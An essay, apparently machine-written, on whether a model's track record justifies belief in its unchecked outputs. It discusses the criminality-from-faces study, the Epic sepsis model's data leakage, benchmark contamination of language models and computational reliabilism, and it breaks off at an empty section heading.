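# Empirical Success and Epistemic Legitimacy in Opaque AI Models

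## What separates a model that works from one that deserves belief?

Most artificial intelligence models in use today learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data, so nobody writes down the rules by which the model recognises a tumour or answers a question. The outputs are often right, but usually nobody, including the engineers, can fully explain why the model produced a particular one. People who use them rely on the models' track record instead. Whether a good record entitles them to believe the next, unchecked output is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief. Hospitals and police forces also face this question in practice.

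Wu and Zhang (2016) trained a network to sort identity photographs of men into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network performed well, but believing its results would have had serious consequences. They later reissued the paper behind a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. Their collection held 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or visible scars. A web crawler gathered the 1,126 photographs used as non-criminals. The other 730 came from police sources. Chinese public-security authorities had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied 400 under a confidentiality agreement.

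### How the network learned, and how well it scored

Each photograph carried a label, "criminal" or "non-criminal". Training a network means showing it labelled pictures, comparing its output with the labels, and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures, so researchers test it on pictures they kept out of training. Wu and Zhang split the collection into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been the test set. They repeated the full rotation ten times.

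The labels in such a test are its ground truth, the answers that testers mark the model against, regardless of how they got them. The best of four programs, a convolutional neural network (a standard design for images), matched these labels on 89.51% of the photographs. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have scored about 61%, because that is the share of photographs that came from the web.

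Wu and Zhang also reported an AUC of 0.954, a figure that people often misread. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct alarms against false ones at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random pair correctly: here, that it gives a man from the police set a higher "criminal" score than a man from the web set. It is not the share of men classified correctly. To get verdicts out of scores somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, showed that with two groups of equal size the AUC normally exceeds the share of correct verdicts even at the best cut-off. For a regular, symmetric curve their formulas imply

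$$\text{AUC} = \frac{D}{D-1}\left(1 - \frac{\ln D}{D-1}\right), \qquad \text{share correct} = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{1+\sqrt{D}},$$

where D is the odds of a correct verdict in one group multiplied by the odds of a correct verdict in the other. An AUC of 0.954 makes D about 74 and the share correct about 89.6%, almost exactly what Wu and Zhang measured. The philosopher Juan Durán, who discusses the case at length, slips on this point: Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, takes 0.954 to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly.

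### A check that could not tell faces from photographs

Wu and Zhang expected disbelief and tried to disprove their own result. They replaced the real labels with random ones and ran everything again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about what chance would produce. This rules out one explanation, that the procedure was rewarding memorisation, for example because test photographs had leaked into the training set. If it had been, accuracy would have been high with the random labels too.

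They went on to conclude that only an intrinsic separation between the two groups could explain the jump from 48% to 89.51%. That may be so, but a separation between the two groups of *photographs* would be enough. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the men's faces and also their link to the website or police file each picture came from. A network that had learned what criminals look like would drop to chance under the shuffle, and so would one that had learned to tell company portraits from government ones, so the check can't distinguish between the two explanations. Holding out a tenth of the pictures doesn't solve this problem, because a random division of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both parts, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

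The two sets of photographs came from different sources. By Wu and Zhang's own account, the police photographs were ordinary government-issued portraits, while organisations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the others for their websites. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, pointed out that this might have affected the features that supposedly identified criminals. In Wu and Zhang's table of averages, the angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth was 23.4% smaller in the police set, and the upper lip was 19.6% more curved (their prose swaps the two percentages). Both measurements change when a person smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for expression, though not for faint differences such as relaxed versus strained, and that their Chinese colleagues saw the web faces as more relaxed,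 not as smiling. But the network could have been detecting any difference in expression, including how relaxed the men looked. Wu and Zhang had also added visible noise to the pictures to mask traces of particular cameras, and the network still scored 76.88%, but that kind of noise doesn't remove a smile.

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed how easily a difference in image source can produce scores like these. They trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 faces from a public research collection, using the directions of edges in small patches of each image. It scored 95.86% on held-out pictures. But when they tested it on 689 faces from a third collection, of people with no particular reason to have a criminal record, it labeled 63% of them criminal. The experiment proves that a score this high is no evidence about faces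 when all the pictures with one label come from one kind of source and all the pictures with the other label come from another. It doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network also relied on differences between sources. Outsiders had only six sample photographs and some composite faces to examine, and the smile explanation remains a conjecture, though a good one.

The labels would have been flawed even with better photographs, because a conviction records only what a court decided. Calling Bullshit cites research in which juries more readily convicted unattractive defendants, so a network could learn which faces juries tend to convict. Wu and Zhang conceded that taking convictions at face value as ground truth was "a serious oversight". Bowyer and colleagues make a stronger objection with a thought experiment about five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, after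 he decides to commit it, after he commits it, while he is in prison, and after his release. Any rule for labelling the five photographs assumes a theory of when and how criminality starts to show in a face, and no such theory is plausible.

### Success, reliability and legitimacy

The network had **empirical success**, meaning a record of outputs that turned out right or useful in the cases where someone checked. It lacked **epistemic legitimacy**, which a model has when people are entitled to rely on its outputs in unchecked cases, on grounds that others can examine and challenge. A third property, **reliability**, is a process's tendency to give true outputs over a stated range of cases. A record of success is evidence of reliability, sometimes very good evidence, but it can also arise by chance, as when a coin lands heads six times in a row.

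To get from success to legitimacy one needs, to begin with, a stated claim. "This picture came from the police set" and "this man is a criminal" are different claims, and the 89.51% supports the former well and the latter hardly at all. One also needs a stated range of cases. Error on a test set estimates error in use only under conditions, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) spells out: the test set must be large enough, and the cases met in use must follow the same distribution as the test data. Wu and Zhang themselves worked out what happens when they do not. Men from police sources made up 39% of their collection, whereas they put the crime rate in China at 0.36%. Taking 89% as the chance that the network flags a convicted man and 7% as the chance that it flags anyone else, Bayes's rule gives

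$$P(\text{criminal} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 4.4\%.$$

Within the collection, the same two rates mean that a flag is right about 89% of the time. Wu and Zhang offered the calculation to calm their critics, and they opposed any practical use of the method. The calculation also shows that the network's success in the collection cannot carry over to the general public, even if the network had learned something about faces.

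Finally, other people must be able to dispute the evidence. Wu and Zhang's work only partly meets this requirement. Because of confidentiality, they lacked data on the men's social and economic position, and they suspected that controlling for it would have lowered the scores. But they described where the photographs came from, which allowed others to find the flaws in their claim.

Legitimacy in this sense does not guarantee truth. Mukundan and colleagues observe that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds, and that a well-founded forecast can fail because something unlikely happens. A man the network flagged might really have been a thief, but the network's output would not have justified anyone in thinking so.

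### What opacity adds

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the ones that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque when a being of that person's nature could not know them all. Humphreys had simulations in mind, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to current language models, arguing that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output as it is produced, and that it isn't obvious they always could afterwards.

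Publishing the weights does not solve this problem. AlexNet, the network that Wu and Zhang adapted, has about sixty million weights in its original form, and anyone with a copy can read each one. But they would not know which weights, in which combination, determined whether a given face was classified as "criminal" or "non-criminal", or whether that combination responds to bone structure or to a smile.

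The photographs, not the model's opacity, made the belief in criminal faces unwarranted, and Calling Bullshit rejected it without examining the algorithm. But opacity did remove an easy way to notice the problem. If the network had been a readable rule about the corners of the mouth, the researchers would probably have caught the mistake before publication.

How much this loss matters depends on what justification is, which philosophers disagree about. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends wholly on things within the believer's own perspective, such as reasons available on reflection. Externalists deny this, and many of them think the reliability of the process that produced a belief counts toward its justification, whether or not the believer knows of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*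 describes Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power and finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that Norman's belief is not justified, while some externalists accept that it is justified.

Durán applies the contrast to algorithms but gives the terms different meanings. For him, justification is internal when it comes from exposing the algorithm's workings, and external when it comes from signs of reliability that do not require seeing inside, a view he calls computational reliabilism. But a doctor who has read a sound trial of an opaque diagnostic model has reasons available on reflection, which should satisfy an internalist about belief, even if she knows nothing about how the model works. Epistemic legitimacy as defined above requires grounds that can be shown to somebody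 else, which Norman lacks on any theory. The definition leaves open whether those grounds must include an account of the mechanism.

### Whose legitimacy?

Writing on AI regulation uses "legitimacy" in both an older political sense and an epistemic one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses it politically, to mean a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Good performance does not guarantee that belief. Abiri argues that social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Mukundan and colleagues write instead about whether an inference is legitimate. Their example is an employer whose model accurately predicts how long staff will stay, and who reads a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. The inference is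 legitimate only if the evidence supports that claim about the applicant. They want institutions to state such claims, lay out the evidence for them, submit to independent review and keep to the uses that the evidence covers.

A model can have political legitimacy without epistemic legitimacy, or the reverse. A parliament could authorise a face-sorting system through an impeccable procedure, with appeals and plain-language letters of explanation, and the sorting would still be baseless. A well-tested model run by a company that nobody chose may deserve belief but lack political legitimacy. Abiri counts opacity as a defect of political legitimacy however accurate the system is, because people cannot accept reasons they never receive. That may well be right, but it is a different objection from saying that the outputs are unsupported. From here on, "legitimacy" without an adjective means epistemic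 legitimacy.

Wu and Zhang's network had a real record of success, but that leaves open what such a record proves about cases outside it. The researchers tried random labels on three other sets of faces to see whether the programs could fit noise, and used new photographs of ten students to see whether the verdicts held steady across pictures of the same man. But every accuracy figure came from the one original collection and its labels. This raises the question of how much a check can show when it relies on the source it is supposed to test. Philosophers call the pure form of this problem, in which the premises defending a source come from that source, epistemic circularity. For a more independent check, Bowyer and colleagues suggest cropping two people from the same group photograph, one with a criminal record and the other the most similar-looking person without one, and seeing whether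 the network can still tell which is which.

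## How much does a record of past success prove?

Many models have a longer and more trustworthy record than Wu and Zhang's face-sorting network. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), however, the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that even an excellent record does not by itself entitle scientists to rely on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). He calls the appeal to past success "brute inductive" because it projects the past success rate forward without explaining why the successes occurred.

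### Duede's argument

Duede rejects appeals to the record of deep learning as a whole, because nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train a reliable model. Those failures are not evidence for or against a particular network, so a scientist has to look at that network's own record, usually its score on held-out test data.

Test data are normally a random sample from the same pool as the training data, so a good score supports predictions about that pool. But Duede points out that many real quantities have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. A test set may contain many odd cases and still miss most kinds of odd case. A large network can also fit the same training data in many ways, and networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem **underspecification**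 in 2020. The networks' opacity makes it hard for scientists to identify and discard the ones that rely on the wrong features.

Duede concludes that the record alone doesn't justify believing that an opaque model is reliable, because scientists who have only the record can't establish the conditions under which the model works and the limits beyond which it fails. The model may still be reliable, and Duede thinks scientists can be justified in believing so on other grounds, though not on those that justify trust in instruments or experts. A companion paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), gives the record more weight. It accepts that high test accuracy provides strong inductive support, but objects that such support typically falls short of the standard of justification in most disciplines.

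### Inside and outside the tested range

If the cases a model is used on are random draws from the same pool as its test cases, most of Duede's worries lose their force. Hidden failures don't matter if the test set was fresh. Underspecification doesn't matter either, because two networks with the same error rate on the pool have the same error rate on new draws from it, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

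A random sample can be used to estimate a model's error rate even when some kinds of case are rare. A kind that turns up once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, but rare cases taken together appear in roughly the proportion in which they occur. Each output is either right or wrong, so the error rate cannot have the undefined variance that makes averages of some fat-tailed quantities useless. Fat tails become a problem when a few errors do vastly more harm than the rest, because a test of 1,000 cases may then be a very poor guide to the average harm from relying on the model.

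So the argument refutes induction from a record only when it extends to cases outside the range tested. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* similarly describes the standard approach as holding that, when the conditions on the test hold, inductive evidence alone establishes reliability, whether or not the model is opaque.

Duede could reply that the conditions almost never hold. Next year's patients are not a random draw from last year's, and people build models mostly to use them somewhere new. This is a good reply, but it applies to readable models too. Learning theorists have proved, in the "no free lunch" theorems, that no method of learning from data succeeds without an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for certain patterns over others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) asks what could justify that bias, and the question arises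 for any learning algorithm.

Opacity adds uncertainty about the range of situations in which a model's past success is a reliable guide. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". People have a fair idea which situations those are for a thermometer, but often not for an opaque network. For example, a new brand of scanner might ruin the network's performance or make no difference, and people cannot tell which from the old test score.

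### What 1,000 correct answers prove

Even inside the range, a record proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a model has faced 1,000 cases and made no errors. Its true error rate *p* could still be above zero, because a model that seldom errs will often get through 1,000 cases without a mistake. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

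If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials therefore do not rule out an error rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 errors in a million uses. To lower the bound to one error in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

The calculation needs several assumptions, and each of them often fails:

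- The trials must be independent. If the 1,000 cases are scans of only 50 patients, and errors tend to recur within a patient, the evidence is closer to 50 trials, for which the bound is about 5.8%.
- The cases must come from the same distribution as the cases in use, and the model must stay the same. An update starts the count again.
- Somebody must have noticed every error, which requires correct ground truth.
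- Nobody may have picked the model *because* it had a clean record. Suppose a company trains 20 models, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, and tests each on its own 1,000 cases. The chance that at least one comes through clean is about 64%. This is where Duede's unseen failures do matter.

The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all cases. If 20 of the 1,000 patients were children, zero errors on those 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% for children.

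Small samples also mislead people about which model is better. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that a new method's published ranking above older ones was due to chance. This probability exceeded the study's threshold in 86% of the papers on image classification and 53% of the papers on segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image.

More data would tighten all these estimates but would not help with the cases outside the range, as Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in a general form in *Statistics in the Age of AI*. Two hypotheses can predict exactly the same observations, however many one collects, but give different answers to the question of interest. An estimator that converged on the right answer under both hypotheses would have to approach two different values on the same data, which is impossible. For example, if the disease and the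 scanner used for the sickest patients go together in all the data from one hospital, then "the network detects the disease" and "the network detects the scanner" are two such hypotheses. A larger sample from that hospital would not make them easier to tell apart. To do that, researchers need to collect a different kind of data or use knowledge from elsewhere.

### Tests that a shortcut would fail

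The different data should provide what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a **severe test** of a claim, which is a test the model would probably have failed if the claim were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea to predictive algorithms and cites Mayo's 2018 book for the principle that a claim gains credibility by passing such a test. A model can therefore pass an enormous number of tests and add almost no credibility to a claim, if it would have passed them whether or not the claim was true.

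Mayo's criterion concerns the test and does not by itself give a probability that the claim is true. Bayes's rule does, through the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

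Suppose a hospital has a network for reading scans, and its doctors think it equally likely that the network has learned the real signs of disease or a shortcut, such as the type of scanner. The prior probability that it has learned the real signs is 0.5. The doctors test it on held-out scans from their own hospital, where a network of either kind would pass 95% of the time, and it passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the probability stays at 0.5.

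Then they test the network at another hospital, with different scanners. A network that had learned the real signs would pass with probability 0.9, and one that had learned the shortcut would pass with probability 0.2. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability that the network learned the real signs to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. A failure would have lowered it to about 0.11. If a test at a third hospital is just as informative and the network passes again, the probability rises to about 0.95. But if the third hospital uses the same scanners as the second, a network that passed at the second by using the shortcut would probably pass at the third too, so the extra pass adds little evidence.

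The figure of 0.2 is the weak point because it doesn't come from the record. The doctors have to think of shortcuts the network might be using and judge whether those would fail at the new hospital, which is harder when nobody can see what the network responds to. Blind and randomised tests reduce the need for such guesses but don't remove it.

Some severe tests can be run without data from a new hospital. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose changing a patient's data in a way that has a known medical meaning and checking whether the prediction moves in the right direction. For example, a higher score for organ failure should not lower the predicted risk of death. In a pilot on a public dataset of heart patients, three models violated five such rules at rates of 27% to 87%, a problem that could not be seen from their AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Some violations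 may be less serious than they look, since changing one measurement while holding the others fixed can describe a patient who is very unlikely to exist.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States ran into these difficulties with a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and needs early treatment. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its track record misled people even though it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and is far simpler than a neural network.

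The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, none of which had been used to build it, and reported an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about 12% of these alerts were correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

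The gap arose from differing definitions of sepsis as well as from the change of hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis was and when it began. Both figures could therefore be correct for different claims, but a hospital wants to know about sepsis that its doctors have not yet noticed.

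Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospitals, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times, each time excluding more of the late predictions. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
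|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is what random scores would produce. In the last row the alerts were right about as often as if the hospital had picked patients by lottery. (Some press reports gave 0.53, which is the figure for predictions before blood cultures only.)

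The likely explanation is **data leakage**, meaning that the model's inputs included information that would not be available in genuine use. Those inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors place when they suspect sepsis. A model that had learned to reproduce doctors' suspicions would do well in the first row of the table and badly in the last. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, told reporters that the team suspected the data encoded clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. Epic replied, in a statement to the trade publication Becker's, that other organisations using different workflows had published evidence of benefit to patients. That may be true, because an alert can help a busy ward even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, but it would not show that the model predicts sepsis early.

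The results also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, which found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis and complex illness were common.

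Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own patients. It is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the company's own 0.83 to 0.86. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the figures only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version's performance, measured by running it silently on the same patients, did not hold up under this restriction. Because both versions used the same patients' records, the limited information in early records cannot fully explain the poor results in 2024.

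False alarms remain common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get very different results.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system, in which clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Under the definition most common in research, discarding predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUC, but that definition already dates sepsis from a culture or an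 antibiotic order, so the restriction could hardly have removed many predictions. A stricter check, which discarded predictions made after the first lactate test, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

Evidence against a model doesn't necessarily end its use. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the first outside validation, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version, and 95 had the second.

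### When the test is in the training data

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They train the models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. If the test questions leak into the training data, which researchers call **benchmark contamination**, a model that remembers the answers will pass along with one that can solve the problems, and the likelihood ratio drops towards 1.

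SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the task never explicitly asked for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A capable programmer who had never seen the fix would probably fail that task, so a correct answer was evidence of memory. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the problems.

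The marking was also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination inflates a score and bad marking can lower it, so the published score could have been too high or too low. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

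Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found more direct evidence in four public base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet trained further as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, even copied a misspelling of "example". The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with any answer options and the reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

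They then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted average can understate a model's ability, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers. ERNIE can presumably write more than the 4% of HumanEval programs still counted as correct after the adjustment. The adjusted average can also overstate ability, because strict matching misses questions that a model has absorbed but can't recite.

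Other studies suggest that the effect varies widely in size. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Reddy found signs of contamination in 13.8% of them and estimated that contamination added three to five percentage points to accuracy. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) asked models to fill in missing passages of public texts and found that fewer than 0.15% of nearly 1.3 million responses came close to the original wording. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting, but weaker evidence that earlier exposure had not helped them, because familiarity with a text can help a model even when it doesn't quote the text.

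A better check for memorization is to change the tasks. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and alters the requirements or the starting code so that a remembered solution no longer works. When Qin and colleagues ran it, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, and those successes are much harder to attribute to recall than the scores on the original tasks.

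## Is reliability enough if nobody knows how the model works?

Suppose testers have thoroughly tested a model on fresh cases of the kind it will be used on, checked for data leaks and shortcuts, and found it right 99% of the time, but nobody can say how it gets its answers. Some philosophers hold that people can then be justified in believing its next output, and that understanding the mechanism is desirable but not essential. Their view descends from **process reliabilism**, the theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight and memory usually pass this test, and wishful thinking fails it. A small child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, although she knows nothing about retinas and could not defend the accuracy of her eyes.

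Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. If scientists had to check every step of a computation to be justified in believing its result, they would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results. Similarly, mathematicians cannot check every whole number, but they still prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek proposed four sources of reliability for simulations: verifying and validating the program, checking that its results are robust, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. The analogy with mathematics is slightly too favorable to simulations, because induction is a method of proof and none of these four sources is.

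### Durán's two definitions

Durán has since extended the view to machine learning, where he contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. Under the transparency definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Under the reliability definition, which Durán prefers, the belief is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To make a system reliable, people must specify, code, implement and maintain it in line with a range of "reliability indicators".

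Durán describes the indicators both as markers of competence and as things that confer reliability, and he declines to settle the metaphysics. The difference matters for legitimacy. Suppose a company carefully built and tested an excellent diagnostic model, then lost every record of doing so. The model would still be reliable, so by Durán's definition doctors would be justified in believing its outputs. But, like BonJour's clairvoyant, the doctors would have no grounds to show anyone. Computational reliabilism supports legitimacy only if the indicators are evidence that people can inspect.

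Durán also prefers to treat reliability as a propensity, whereas he reads Goldman as treating it as a frequency. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method would usually give good results "over an appropriate range of cases if and when they occur". Propensity suits unchecked outputs better because it covers cases that haven't come up yet. But nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán needs indicators, which he sorts into three types.

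The most familiar type of indicator is technical performance, or how well people have built, tested and maintained the program. For a model that forecasts the course of a disease, one such indicator is how its forecasts compare with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán's cautionary example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had not tested the software enough to catch critical bugs, the error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from hurting someone.

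Another type, scientific practice, concerns whether the program builds in accepted concepts, theories and expertise. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It used a knowledge graph, a network of recorded relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán compares it with an imaginary system that suggests the same drug through what he calls "just a bunch of data analysis", and he thinks the real system's outputs are better justified. He puts Wu and Zhang's face-sorting network in the same class as the imaginary system, because it builds in no accepted theory of crime.

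The remaining type is acceptance by research communities, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability. It covers debates, replication attempts and checks against what scientists already believe. After the BenevolentAI researchers announced their result, other scientists objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely agreed and accepted conditions on the claim, and later laboratory work supported them.

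### Which cases fix the reliability?

The oldest objection to reliabilism is the generality problem. Any process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and some types are more reliable than others. Suppose a network has read 900 scans of adults and 100 of children, and was right about 891 of the adults and 59 of the children. It now reads a new scan of a child. If the process is described as "this network reading a scan", it is right 95% of the time. If it is described as "this network reading a child's scan", it is right 59% of the time. The scan may also be the only one of a left-handed child on a portable machine, and under a description that fits only this scan, the reliability is either 100% or 0%. The output would then be justified exactly when it is true, and the theory could no longer explain how justification differs from truth.

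Machine learning makes the problem unusually precise, because testers can measure a model's accuracy on any group of cases for which they have answers. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses machine learning as a test case for this reason. He separates two questions that reliabilists tend to run together: which cases they should use to measure reliability, and how they should turn the results into a score. David Henderson and Terence Horgan propose including cases in other possible worlds as well as actual ones. Buijsman considers this proposal and asks whether the range should instead be much smaller. A wide range protects against models that succeed only by luck in the actual world, but a doctor does not need to know how a model would do in worlds with different diseases.

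A reasonable practical reply is to use the narrowest group for which adequate statistics exist, a rule Hans Reichenbach proposed for probabilities in general. In the example, the doctor should go by the 59%. This reply is incomplete for opaque models, because the difference that affects the model's performance may be one that nobody thought to record. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in real-world use.

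Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He thinks this explains the mixed results of Watson for Oncology, an IBM cancer-treatment adviser that he regards as a success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. The example also shows that local reliability is hard to measure, because agreement with local doctors doesn't establish that an output is right, and some of the mismatch may reflect differences in what hospitals could offer or preferred to do.

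Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, raised a related difficulty about errors that are rare but grotesque. As Durán reports it, reliability depends on the quality of outputs as well as their frequency. If two networks each label 99.9% of photographs correctly, but one fails by mistaking a wolf for a husky and the other by mistaking a school bus for an ostrich, they are equally reliable by a pure count of errors. A reliabilist can keep the count and still explain why people trust the second network less. Mistaking a bus for an ostrich is evidence that the network relies on something quite different from what people assumed, so its accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of photograph. The count is still right for the range tested, but the strange error is a reason to claim reliability only for a narrow range.

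### When the indicators disagree

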